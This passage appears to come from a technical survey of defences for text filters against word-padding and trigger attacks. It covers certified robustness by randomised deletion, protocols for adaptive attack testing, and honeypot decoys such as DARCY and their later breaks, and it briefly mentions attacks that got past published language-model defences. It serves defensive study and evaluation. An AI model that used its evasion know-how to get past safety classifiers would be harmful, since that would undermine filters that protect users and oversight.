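Scoring parts separately makes false positives more likely in long texts. If each part of an innocent message has an independent 1% chance of a false positive, a message with 20 parts has an 18% chance. A classifier that sees one sentence at a time may also flag a quoted threat that the next sentence condemns, or miss a threat that depends on two sentences together.

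Attackers who can change words can still evade a monotone model. Microsoft points out that malware authors would have to remove malicious features to evade such a model. This may break their program, whereas a spammer can just misspell a word. The non-negative toy filter with a bias of -1.6 flags "cheap pills now" with any padding, but misspelling both "cheap" and "pills" lowers the score to -1.3. An operator could count a word's known misspellings and synonyms as the same feature, much as Gimenez and colleagues suggest for program functions that do the same job. Swapping one for another would then leave the score unchanged, but a misspelling the operator had not anticipated would still lower it. Herzog and colleagues note that a monotone design also doesn't protect the training data.

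In *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) applied monotone layers to a small language model that summarises news articles, rather than to a classifier. The model was a version of T5 with about 60 million parameters. They constrained only the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. They left the attention layers, which relate words to each other, unconstrained so that these could still handle negation and contrast.

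In a test on 100 articles, an attack that replaced up to five words or word fragments per article succeeded on 69% of them with the original model, 63% with an ordinary model trained further on summaries, and 19% with the monotone version. Across 200 articles, summary quality fell only slightly, from 25.0 to 24.2 on a standard measure of overlap with human-written summaries.

The model as a whole is not monotone, because added words can still change the attention layers' output. The researchers also tested putting short sequences in front of the text, which is closer to word insertion. The sequences raised the loss by less than 1% in all three models, too little to show whether the constraint helped.

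Part of the improvement against word replacement may also come from a weaker attack. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the constraint shrinks the gradients the attack uses to choose replacements. Kouzemtchenko had earlier seen this effect give misleading results in a malware detector trained with distillation, in which a network learns from another network's softened outputs. Direct attacks on that detector mostly failed, but 95.3% of the examples made to fool an unprotected network also fooled the detector.

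## Certifying a verdict against a limited number of added words

A monotone classifier keeps its verdict however many words an attacker adds, but it ignores most of the evidence that a message is acceptable. An operator who only needs protection against a limited number of added words can use that evidence and still have a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the verdict on a particular text.

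For a filter that adds up word weights, sorting the weights is enough to certify a verdict. For a neural network, trying every possible addition is infeasible. In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) calculate that checking every file within 128 byte edits of a given one would take more than 10^308 runs of a malware detector. Their method, randomised deletion, takes a few thousand runs and works with any classifier.

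### Voting on shortened copies

To classify a text, the method takes four steps.

1. Make many copies of the text.
2. In each copy, delete every word independently with probability p, and keep the rest in order.
3. Classify each copy with an ordinary classifier, the base model.
4. Flag the text if the share of copies judged harmful exceeds a set level, such as one half.

A classifier trained on whole texts usually does badly on such fragments. Huang and colleagues therefore train the base model on fragments too. They delete words from each training text at the same rate and keep its label. Unlike retraining on padded messages, this doesn't require the operator to guess which words an attacker will add.

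A text of n words has 2^n possible copies, so the program estimates the harmful share from a random sample. One sample decides the verdict, and a second gives a lower confidence limit for the harmful share, which the certificate uses instead of the estimate. If 99% of the sampled copies look harmful, the 95% limit is about 0.987 for a sample of 4,000 and about 0.953 for a sample of 100. The chance that an unlucky sample makes the certificate cover more added words than it should is at most 5%.

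The proof applies to the exact harmful share, but a filter in use only estimates it. A padded message whose exact share is just above the flagging level may therefore still get through by chance.

### The guarantee for added words

Suppose an attacker adds r words to a text x, producing x′. In a copy of x′, each added word disappears with probability p, so all r disappear together with probability p^r. What remains is then a random selection of the original words, distributed exactly like a copy of x. The base model judges such a copy harmful with probability h(x), the harmful share of the original. In the worst case, it judges every other copy acceptable. Therefore

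h(x′) ≥ p^r × h(x).

Neither the choice of words nor their position affects this bound. It agrees with the general theorem in RS-Del, which covers any two texts and gives the lower bound

p^(length of x′ - length of x) × (h(x) - 1 + p^d),

where d is the number of original words that the attacker removed or replaced. If the attacker only adds words, d is zero and the expression reduces to p^r × h(x).

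A flagged text with r added words stays flagged as long as p^r × h(x) is above the flagging level t, so the certificate covers up to log(t/h(x)) / log p added words, rounded down. The table gives the results for h(x) = 0.99, where 99% of the original text's copies look harmful.

| Deletion probability | Words kept from a 20-word message, on average | Certified additions, flagging above 50% | Certified additions, flagging above 5% |
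|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 6 | 28 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 13 | 58 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 67 | 297 |

The last row is not achievable for a 20-word message because 82% of its copies would be empty, and the base model must give every empty copy the same verdict. If that verdict is "acceptable", the model can label at most 18% of the copies harmful, so a majority vote never flags the message. If it is "harmful", a majority vote flags every 20-word message, including harmless ones.

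The same problem limits longer texts. To certify r additions by majority vote, the operator has to delete all but about 0.69 × n/r words of an n-word text, on average. If the attacker can double the length of the message, each copy keeps less than one of the original words on average. Flagging the message when more than 5% of copies are flagged, instead of a majority, raises this to about three words.

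The lower flagging level more than quadruples the number of certified additions, but the filter then flags any acceptable message if more than one in twenty of its copies look harmful. With the toy filter as the base model and p at 0.9, a copy of "cheap pills now" looks harmful if it keeps "cheap" or "pills", so the harmful share is 1 - 0.9², or 19%. Adding the four benign words lowers the share to 15.6%, which is above the guaranteed minimum of 12.5%. A copy of the innocent message "minutes of the meeting on cheap flights" looks harmful only if it keeps "cheap" and loses both "meeting" and "minutes". This happens in 8.1% of copies, which is enough for the filter to flag the message.

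At a flagging level of 10%, the filter flags only the advertisement and certifies that verdict against six added words. A level of 5% certifies it against 12 but also flags the innocent message. Even at 10%, the filter misses spam with only one telling word, because each copy has only a one-in-ten chance of keeping that word.

### Certifying a message that has already arrived

These calculations start from a harmful message before the attack. An operator sees only what arrives, and may want to know whether an accepted message could be padded spam. The same inequality answers this when rearranged:

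h(x) ≤ h(x′) / p^r.

Suppose p is 0.9 and only 1% of an accepted message's copies look harmful. If someone made that message by adding r words to an original, the share of the original's copies that look harmful is at most 0.01/0.9^r, which is below 50% for any r up to 37. So nobody could have produced the message by adding 37 or fewer words to one that a majority vote would have flagged. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, explain the reversal in general terms: to certify a received text against insertions, the defender has to consider the texts that deletions could produce from it.

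RS-Del's table of formulas counts edits from the attacked text back to the original, so its row for deletions applies when an attacker adds words to a known spam message. With the same deletion rate and 99% vote, that row gives a guarantee against six added words, and a reader who used the row for insertions by mistake would claim 37.

A spammer also doesn't need to make a message look so clean. If the harmful share of an accepted message is 40%, the certificate covers only two added words. An operator could send accepted messages with small certificates to a human reviewer, which has the same effect as lowering the flagging level for review.

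### Results on malware and text

Huang and colleagues applied randomised deletion to MalConv, a malware detector that reads raw bytes. The table shows results on one of their two collections of Windows programs. The certificates cover any mixture of added, deleted and replaced bytes.

| Bytes deleted | Accuracy without attack | Median certified edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | None |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 |
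| 97% | 97.4% | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 |

At a deletion rate of p, a majority vote can certify at most log 0.5 / log p edits, even if it is unanimous. For these rates, the limits are 6, 22, 68, 138 and 692. The median certificates are almost the same as these limits, so for a typical file the base model was nearly certain and only the deletion rate limited the certificate. Programs are long enough to tolerate such heavy deletion. At 99.5%, a copy of a typical file still kept more than a thousand bytes, and the certified 137 bytes were about 0.06% of the file. Lowering the threshold for flagging files as malicious raised the median certificate for malicious files to as many as 582 bytes without reducing accuracy. Deletion did more harm on the second collection, where it lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 92.1% at a rate of 97% and to 86.9% at 99%.

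Messages are much shorter than programs. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to more than two classes and tested it on five collections of English text, with RoBERTa as the base model. Each cell in the last three columns gives accuracy without an attack, followed by the median number of certified word edits.

| Collection and average length | Ordinary RoBERTa | 90% deleted | 95% deleted | 99% deleted |
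|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, news topics, 38 words | 94.8% | 91.7%, 3 | 87.8%, 3 | 25.1%, 0 |
| IMDB, film reviews, 231 words | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2 | 85.6%, 3 | 68.0%, 6 |
| SpamAssassin, email, 228 words | 98.0% | 97.8%, 6 | 97.8%, 10 | 84.2%, 25 |
| LUN, unreliable news, 270 words | 99.2% | 98.3%, 6 | 96.1%, 10 | 86.9%, 19 |
| SatNews, satirical news, 385 words | 94.2% | 93.2%, 5 | 92.1%, 8 | 85.8%, 16 |

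The method suits spam well. Deleting 95% of the words hardly affected accuracy, presumably because many words in a typical spam email indicate the same verdict. When 99% are deleted, an average email keeps two or three words and accuracy falls to 84.2%. An average news article keeps 0.4 words at that rate, and accuracy is 25%, no better than guessing among the four topics.

Film reviews did worse than emails of the same length, and Huang and colleagues suggest this is because one word, such as "not", can decide the verdict. One word can also decide the verdict on many threats and insults, which are often even shorter. None of the five collections covers hate speech or threats, and certification could reduce performance considerably more for them than for spam.

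Certification also takes a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues classified 1,000 copies of each text for the verdict and 4,000 for the certificate, which took about 3.3 seconds per email on an Nvidia A100 processor. At that speed, certifying a million emails a day would take about 38 such processors running continuously. An operator who only wants verdicts can use fewer copies, and the researchers used 100 in their attack tests. Each training pass through the data takes less computation than usual because the copies are so short.

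### Matching the deletion rate to the length

A single deletion rate is a compromise, because it leaves short messages with too little text and long ones with more than the base model needs. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the rate rise with the length of the text:

deletion rate = max(minimum rate, 1 - k/length),

where k is roughly the number of words to keep. With a minimum of 90%, they set k to 23 for the SpamAssassin emails. A 1,000-word email then has a deletion rate of 97.7% and keeps about 23 words, compared with 100 at a fixed rate of 90%.

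The proof becomes harder because adding words to a message can also raise its deletion rate. Even when all the added words are deleted, the resulting copy tends to be shorter than a copy made from the original message. The certificate must therefore hold even if the base model recognises harm mainly in longer copies, which the attack makes rarer. Huang and colleagues calculate this worst case from the probability of each copy length before and after the attack.

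A second version, AdaptDel+, divides texts into groups by length and searches for the best number of words to keep in each group. The search took 8 to 12 hours per collection on one A100. The table compares both versions with a fixed rate of 90% by accuracy and mean number of certified edits. Yelp is a collection of reviews with five possible ratings.

| Collection | Fixed rate | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
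|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| LUN | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |
| IMDB | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| Yelp | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |

The large gains on the first two collections probably come more from deleting a larger share of the words than from matching the deletion rate to the text's length. AdaptDel+ could use any rate, while the fixed method stayed at 90%. In the CERT-ED experiments, a fixed rate of 95% gave a median of 10 certified edits on both collections, with slightly higher accuracy than AdaptDel+. AdaptDel with a minimum rate of 95% averaged 11.58 on the emails, with 97.7% accuracy. AdaptDel+ was faster, though, and certified an email in about 1.9 seconds.

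### Certified budgets and the size of real attacks

Most of the attacks on spam filters described earlier used more words than these certificates cover. A certificate for ten edits covers the four to seven words that a fully informed attacker needed against logistic regression, and the nine in Lowd and Meek's best query attack. It does not cover the 112 to 149 words that Lowd and Meek's attackers needed without queries, or the 500 that Jorgensen and colleagues added. Even the 25 edits certified at a deletion rate of 99% are far fewer than these. A spammer who can add only a few words therefore has to choose them well, but one without that limit can exceed the certified number of edits using a crude word list.

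A filter can still withstand an attack that exceeds its certificate, because the bound assumes that the base model accepts every copy containing an added word, which real models rarely do. When Huang and colleagues ran six published attacks on their malware detector without limiting the edits, four went well beyond the certified distance. Randomised deletion still gave the lowest attack success rate for four of the six.

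The evidence on text is mixed. Huang and colleagues used BAE-I, an attack that can insert words, and allowed it ten minutes per text. It reduced the accuracy of the ordinary film review classifier to 28.1%, but left the one with randomised deletion at 71.1%. On SpamAssassin, accuracy under attack was 94.8% for the ordinary classifier and 94.9% with randomised deletion, so the attack was too weak to show any benefit from deletion.

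Some of the improvement on film reviews may also come from the classifier's slowness. Attacks on the film review classifier with randomised deletion lasted 461 seconds on average, and the researchers counted an attack that ran out of time as a failure, so an attacker with more time might have done better. RanMASK, an earlier method that masks words instead of deleting them, kept 81.9% accuracy against the same attack, although its proof doesn't cover any inserted words. A larger certificate therefore doesn't guarantee better results against a particular attack.

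### Assumptions behind a certificate

The certificate holds regardless of what the attacker knows. In RS-Del's threat model, the attacker knows the base model, the deletion method, the source of randomness and the certification procedure, and has unlimited computing power. None of this helps an attacker who stays within the limit on added words, because the bound covers every possible addition within that limit. The operator still has to justify the choice of limit.

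A certificate also does not show that the original verdict was correct. If the filter already accepts a threat, the certificate may prove that it will still accept that threat after a few edits. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of texts that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies for a given edit budget. RS-Del reached 91% for a budget of 128 byte edits.

The guarantee also covers added words that change the meaning, so a filter that flags "I will hurt you" with a certificate for one added word must also flag "I will never hurt you".

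The certificate also has to count the kind of edit that the attacker makes. RanMASK and *CluCERT* (2025) limit the number of positions at which two texts differ. Inserting one word at the front shifts every later word, so the padded text can differ almost everywhere. Text-CRS claims to cover insertions but limits the total distance that words move. Huang and colleagues show that inserting one word at the front of an n-word text can use up a distance of 2(n - 1), while the method allows at most n. Its certificate therefore doesn't cover even one inserted word if the text is longer than two words.

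The number of added words depends on how a word is defined. CERT-ED treats anything between two spaces as one word, so if a spammer adds "meeting-attached-minutes-regards", that counts as one insertion. The guarantee still holds because the deletion step removes or keeps the whole string. Splitting one of the original words with a space would count as more than one edit.

### Certificates from 2026

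*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) covers inputs that combine text with numerical data, where an attacker adds a suffix of limited length to the text and makes small changes to the numbers. The method randomly masks or replaces words in the suffix. As with randomised deletion, the guarantee depends on how many words the attacker adds, not on which ones.

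Zargarbashi and colleagues relax the guarantee so that certification takes less computation. Their method, ProxC, replaces most of the runs with a faster check, which could be as simple as whether the model's confidence exceeds a cut-off. They set the cut-off using a sample of ordinary, unattacked inputs, so that on average the check wrongly accepts at most a chosen share of future inputs, such as 5%. An acceptance is wrong if an attack has changed the verdict on that input.

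In a test on images, the standard method certified 70.1%, with 1,950 runs of the model per certificate. ProxC certified 56.1% with a single run, plus 50 to decide the verdict. Using the standard method only on images that ProxC failed to certify brought the total to 72.4%, with an average of 779 runs.

An average guarantee is risky for a filter that looks for something rare. If spam makes up 4% of incoming mail, attackers could get every spam message through without exceeding a 5% limit on wrong approvals across all mail. The operator could instead set the cut-off with a sample of spam alone, so that the 5% limit applies to spam. That sample would have to resemble the spam that attackers start from, an assumption about the attacker that the stricter certificates do not need.

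## Testing the finished defence against an attacker who knows it

Most of the defences described so far have no certificate, and the certificates that exist cover few added words. Beyond those limits, the main evidence that a filter withstands an attack is that somebody tried to get past it and failed. The strength of that evidence depends on how good the attempt was, since padding spam with random dictionary words fails against almost any filter, even one with no defence.

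### A test protocol

A developer could test a finished filter in eight steps.

1. Write down the threat model, including the insertion budget and what the attacker knows.
2. Measure recall and the false positive rate on unaltered messages, and fix the threshold.
3. Replay known attacks against both the original filter and the defended one.
4. Run a fresh search for benign words against the defended filter.
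5. Redesign the search to use what the attacker knows about the defence.
6. Raise the budget until the defence fails.
7. Have people check that the attacked messages are still harmful.
8. Report false positives next to the results under attack.

The first two steps come before any attack. Otherwise, the developer may choose a budget that the filter has already withstood, or lower the threshold until the filter catches the attacked messages.

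Testers usually attack only the messages that the filter caught when they were unaltered, so a low attack success rate can hide poor recall on unaltered messages. Suppose one filter catches 90% of unaltered spam and the attack gets a fifth of that past it, while another catches 70% and the attack gets a tenth of that past it. The second filter has the lower attack success rate, but under attack it flags only 63% of all spam, compared with 72% for the first. It is safer to report the share of all harmful messages that the filter still flags under attack.

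Replaying known attacks takes little effort, and a filter that fails at this stage needs no further testing. The developer can run the tests for retrained filters in order of difficulty, starting with words on the training list and ending with unfamiliar kinds of text.

In the fifth step, the tester studies the defence and adapts the attack to its weaknesses, which a fresh search alone does not do. If the filter was retrained on one word list, the tester draws words from other sources. If it scores each sentence separately, the tester puts the benign words inside the harmful sentence. Randomised deletion slows every attack down, so the tester gives the search plenty of time. If the defence has several parts, such as a classifier and a detector of suspicious padding, an attack must get past all of them, so the search has to target them together.

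For the sixth step, a study of phishing websites offers a model. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, put a price on each change that a phisher could make to a site. A change that takes up to a day costs one unit, and one that takes several weeks, such as building up traffic, costs four. For each phishing site that a classifier caught, they found the cheapest set of changes that would get it accepted. They then calculated how many sites the classifier would still catch at each budget B:

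S(B) = share of caught sites whose cheapest successful attack costs more than B.

All four classifiers ranked a random phishing site above a random legitimate one at least 97.9% of the time, yet the median cost of evading each one was only two units. Each site had just 30 features, so the search for the lowest-cost evasion could be exact, which is rarely possible for text. The attacker in this test only removed signs of phishing. The cost would be the same or lower for an attacker who could also add signs of legitimacy.

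A curve like S(B) lets readers look up the result for whichever budget they consider realistic. For a text filter, the budget would be the number of added words, and the developer should keep raising it until nearly everything gets through.

People then need to check the messages that got past the filter, in the same way as they would check padded training messages.

The last step matters because a filter that flags every message would pass all the other steps. The developer should report a separate figure for legitimate messages that contain the attacker's words, as after retraining.

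### Signs of a flawed test

An attacker who knows the model's parameters can still run any attack available to one who doesn't, and an attacker who may add 50 words can stop at 20. So with the best possible attack at each level, the share of messages that get past the classifier can never fall as the attacker's knowledge or budget grows. If the measured share falls, the search has missed some successful attacks.

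| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Knowing the parameters helps less than seeing verdicts | The gradient is a poor guide to this model, or the attack has a bug |
| A larger budget makes no difference | The search stops too early or gets stuck |
| Random additions work as well as a search | The search makes no use of the model's responses |
| Text that fools another model works better than a direct attack | The direct search misses additions that exist |
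| Many messages withstand unlimited additions, and the filter is not monotone | The search is too weak |
| The attack hardly affects the original filter | The test cannot show whether the defence helps |

The fourth sign exposed the weakness of the malware detector trained with distillation that Kouzemtchenko tested.

Part of the remedy is to assume that each attacker can use every attack available to weaker ones, and to count a message as caught only if none of those attacks gets it past the classifier. If three attacks each get a different 20% of the messages through, an attacker who chooses the right attack for each message can get 60% through. Reporting the three results separately, or averaging them, would suggest that only 20% get through.

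### How much a run of failures shows

Suppose a tester tries the attack on 300 spam messages and none gets through. If the attack worked on 1% of spam, the chance of 300 failures would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the test cannot rule out a success rate of about 1%. When all n attempts fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts, all of which must fail.

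A 1% evasion rate can matter a great deal. A spammer who sends a million messages would get 10,000 through. Someone who wants to threaten one person could send 100 different versions of the threat, and if each had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one did would be 63%.

The calculation assumes that the 300 messages are a random sample of those the filter will face, and it applies only to the attack that the tester ran. Trying one list of benign words on 300 messages gives little evidence about other lists, and a better search could succeed even if a weak one fails every time.

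### DARCY and its decoy words

DARCY shows how much a defence's results can depend on what the attacker knows. Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, designed it to detect universal triggers such as "zoning tapping fiennes". It is based on the honeypot, a decoy used in computer security to attract intruders. DARCY plants decoy words that a search for triggers is likely to find, and a second network flags texts that contain them.

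Suppose the operator of the toy filter adds a decoy by giving the word "gambit" a weight of -5.0 and separately blocking any message that contains it. An attacker who looks for the most negative weight finds "gambit". "Cheap pills now gambit" scores -2.2, which the filter would accept, but the separate block on "gambit" stops it. An attacker who knows about the decoy adds "meeting", "attached", "minutes" and "regards" instead, and the message passes with a score of -0.2, as it did before the decoy was added. The decoy hides the filter's weakness without removing it, and it also blocks innocent messages about chess that use the word.

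DARCY does the same with neural networks in three steps.

1. **Choosing the decoys.** For each class that an attacker might aim for, the program picks one or more words. It tries a random selection of candidates on texts from the other classes and keeps the word that moves their internal representations furthest from what is typical of those classes. Decoys for the same class must have similar embeddings, and decoys for different classes must have dissimilar ones.
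2. **Planting them.** The program adds the decoys to some texts from the other classes, labels the results with the class that the decoys protect, and trains the classifier on these texts along with the ordinary ones.
3. **Training the detector.** A second network learns to tell texts with decoys from ordinary texts, using the output of the classifier's last layer.

In a spam filter, the second step would mean adding decoys to spam and labelling it acceptable, the reverse of retraining on padded messages. The training loss for the classifier is

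loss on ordinary texts + γ × loss on texts with decoys,

where γ sets how much the decoys count. If g(x) is the detector's estimate of the probability that a text x contains a trigger, its loss is

-Σ log(1 - g(x)) over ordinary texts - Σ log g(x′) over texts with decoys.

Le and colleagues use a network instead of looking for the decoy words because an attacker's search may turn up a word that is close to a decoy but not identical.

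The tests of DARCY used film reviews, news topics, and sentences labelled subjective or objective, with three kinds of classifier and attackers at six levels. The percentages in the first two rows are averages over the 12 combinations of classifier and dataset, with five decoys per class.

| Attacker | Has the classifier | Knows of decoys | Has the detector | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
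| Novice | Yes | No | No | 99% |
| Advanced: skips the 20 most promising words at each step | Yes | No | No | 90% |
| Adaptive: trains a copy of the detector | Yes | Yes | No | Almost none with one decoy per class, over 98% with ten or more |
| Advanced adaptive: does both | Yes | Yes | No | Up to 20% lower with five decoys or fewer, no loss with 15 in most tests |
| Oracle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Far fewer, whatever the number of decoys |
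| Black-box: attacks a copy of the classifier | No | No | No | Mixed results |

The number of decoys mattered as soon as the attacker changed the search. The next table gives detection rates for the BERT classifier.

| Dataset | Novice, 1 decoy | Novice, 5 decoys | Advanced, 1 decoy | Advanced, 5 decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (MR) | 84.0% | 100.0% | 50.7% | 85.3% |
| Film reviews (SST) | 83.6% | 100.0% | 1.6% | 89.4% |
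| Subjective or objective | 100.0% | 100.0% | 41.0% | 100.0% |
| News topics | 78.7% | 95.4% | 40.7% | 94.0% |

The advanced attacker does not know about the decoys, but by skipping the obvious words it still got nearly every trigger past a single decoy on one set of reviews. A developer who tested only against the novice attacker would have reported a detection rate of 83.6% on those reviews.

Extra queries hardly helped the adaptive attacker, which is one of the warning signs. Le and colleagues explain that the search for triggers usually ends at the same few decoys, even when it starts from random words, so the attacker never finds out about the rest. This describes one search method, and another might find more. The oracle's success confirms that undetected triggers exist.

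A rival method that Le and colleagues used for comparison gives another warning sign. The defender attacks their own classifier several times and trains a detector on the triggers found. With BERT, this detector caught 87.5% of novice attacks and 95.2% of advanced ones on the first set of film reviews, and 65.7% and 82.5% on the second. An advanced attacker could simply have used the novice's triggers, so the higher figures overstate the protection. Skipping the best words may also have produced triggers that fooled the classifier less often, but detection rates alone cannot show this, because an undetected trigger does no harm if the classifier still labels the text correctly.

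False positive rates varied widely. With five decoys and a novice attacker, the detector flagged between 0.1% and 11.0% of unaltered texts. With one decoy and the recurrent network, it caught 88.4% of advanced attacks on news articles but also flagged 80.4% of the unaltered articles, so the detection rate means little. Even a low false positive rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. On the second set of film reviews, the BERT version with five decoys caught every novice attack and flagged 1.6% of unaltered texts. If one text in 1,000 contained a trigger, about 16 of every 17 texts it flagged would be unaltered.

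Le and colleagues also showed 78 people news articles, some of which contained a three-word trigger that fooled a fake news detector. The trigger lowered the average readability score of 500-word articles only from 7.4 to 7.0 out of 10. This suggests that readers would tolerate the added words, but the study did not test whether the articles kept their meaning, which the seventh step of the protocol requires.

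*Bypassing DARCY Defense* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2024) later introduced an attack designed for DARCY that sharply reduced its detection rate, though the attacker needs access to the detector. *Training with Honeypots* (Simko, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses the decoy idea differently, training language models so that an attack that gets past their safeguards is more likely to produce a useless answer than a dangerous one.

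### Decoys in image classifiers

DARCY adapted an earlier defence that was designed for images. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) planted small patterns of pixels as decoys. Their detector compared the model's internal representation of each image with a signature, the average representation of images containing the decoy. With decoys for every class, it caught at least 94% of the images produced by six attacks that did not account for the decoys, at a false positive rate of 5%.

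Shan and colleagues gave Nicholas Carlini early access to the code for their honeypot defence. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020), he reports that an attack designed for the defence's basic version reduced that version's detection rate to 0%, even at a false positive rate of 10%. He finished the work two and a half hours after first opening the code. Shan and colleagues had already tried an attack of exactly the same form as his first successful one, but it had failed. Carlini could not explain the difference.

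Their threat model assumed that the detector was secret and that the operator could replace the decoys if they leaked. But the 2019 guidance by Carlini and colleagues also requires that an attacker cannot extract the secret. Carlini's attack worked even when the attacker had to estimate the signature from the model.

Shan and colleagues described the break in the final version of their paper and tried two repairs. They planted several decoys per class and compared only a small random part of each image's representation with the signature. On handwritten digits, the random comparison cut the success rate of an attacker who knew the decoys from nearly 90% to 40%, while the extra decoys helped only slightly. They called these results preliminary. The following year, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient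 Descent*, also evaded a version with the random comparison. Their success rate was 100% at a false positive rate of 5%, whereas the success rate originally reported for the same limit on changes to the image was 2%.

### Why the attacker should respond to the defence

These results illustrate why a defence should be tested against attacks adapted to it. Developers usually know which attacks their own test will include, and they can keep adjusting the defence until it passes. Once the filter is in use, attackers can study it for as long as they like and adjust their attacks to it. A test using only attacks that predate the defence is therefore easier than the task the filter has to perform.

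The attack doesn't have to be complicated. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), recommends giving the attack as simple an objective as possible, so that the tester can see what is going wrong when it fails. Carlini followed this advice against the image decoys, and standard gradient descent was enough. Language model defences have fared no better than image defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published language model defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

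The failed attempt by Shan and colleagues is also a reason to have someone else run the test. People who build a defence expect it to work, so they may take a failed attack as confirmation when an outsider would suspect a mistake in the attack.

### Cheap and hurried attackers

An operator might reasonably object that hardly anyone will attack a spam filter in this way. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that security depends on the costs to both attacker and defender. A defence is worthwhile if it makes attacks expensive enough, and an attacker will use the cheapest method that works. The paper quotes the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who asks why he should prioritise attacks of this kind when so many attacks of more common kinds already get past detection.

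Their evidence comes partly from working systems. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from examples designed to fool a model. They also examined about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that a security company's detector had been uncertain about. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and others used tricks that had been known for decades. The first layers of Facebook's spam defences are meant to stop attacks that rely on many queries. Facebook does not respond immediately, so a spammer cannot easily tell which change affected the result.

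*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders cannot access the model or conveniently query it, so the most practical attacks are blind changes that require no knowledge. The paper concludes that most defences against gradient-based attacks have large drawbacks in this field and achieve little.

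The evidence has gaps. A phishing page that the detector confidently accepted would not have been among the uncertain ones, and a padded message that gets through doesn't show how the sender chose the added words. Apruzzese and colleagues say that they cannot prove that real attackers never use gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) also points out that attackers can search without gradients by trying random changes and keeping whichever works best.

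A limit on queries also doesn't make a filter safe from people who know the field. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past detectors that the contestants could only query, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied on their own expertise. The winners were the last to submit and the third-placed team was the first, so the number of queries was a poor measure of how long an attack took.

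Even so, the objection is strong. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a defence that works only against attackers with limited knowledge is still valuable, because such attackers are more common. Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti (2024) found in *Multi-SpacePhish* that realistic, easy changes made phishing detectors perform 3% to 10% worse. Padding is among the easiest attacks on a text filter, and spammers were using it long before anyone published a gradient-based search for words. A filter that stops padding from public word lists but fails against an expert could still block a lot of spam.

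One skilled person can run a compute-intensive search for a universal trigger and share the words, so attackers without the skill or computing power to run the search can still use them.

### Reporting several attackers at once

A developer can report results for both the realistic attacker and the worst one. This table gives invented figures for a spam filter before and after retraining. The original filter flags 0.5% of legitimate mail and the retrained one flags 0.7%.

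| Attacker | Time to prepare | Words added | Spam flagged, original | Spam flagged, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | None | 0 | 98% | 97% |
| Uses a public word list | An hour | 20 | 71% | 95% |
| Uses a public word list | An hour | 100 | 40% | 93% |
| Sees 1,000 verdicts, unaware of the retraining | A day | 20 | 35% | 88% |
| Has the parameters, unaware of the retraining | Three days | 20 | 6% | 76% |
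| Has the parameters and knows of the retraining | Two weeks | 20 | 6% | 41% |
| Has the parameters and knows of the retraining | Two weeks | 100 | 0% | 3% |

An operator can combine these rows with an estimate of how common each kind of attack is. Suppose 80% of spam has no padding, 19% has 20 words from a public list, and 1% has 20 words chosen by the best-informed attacker. The original filter would miss 8.0% of all spam and the retrained one 3.9%, about half as much, even though the best-informed attacker would still get past the retrained filter more than half the time.

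If everyone who pads spam used the best-informed attacker's method, the retrained filter would miss 14.2% and the original 20.4%. With 100 added words instead of 20, both would miss about 22%. The estimate of who is attacking is therefore one of the threat model's assumptions, and the operator has to check it against the padded spam that users report.
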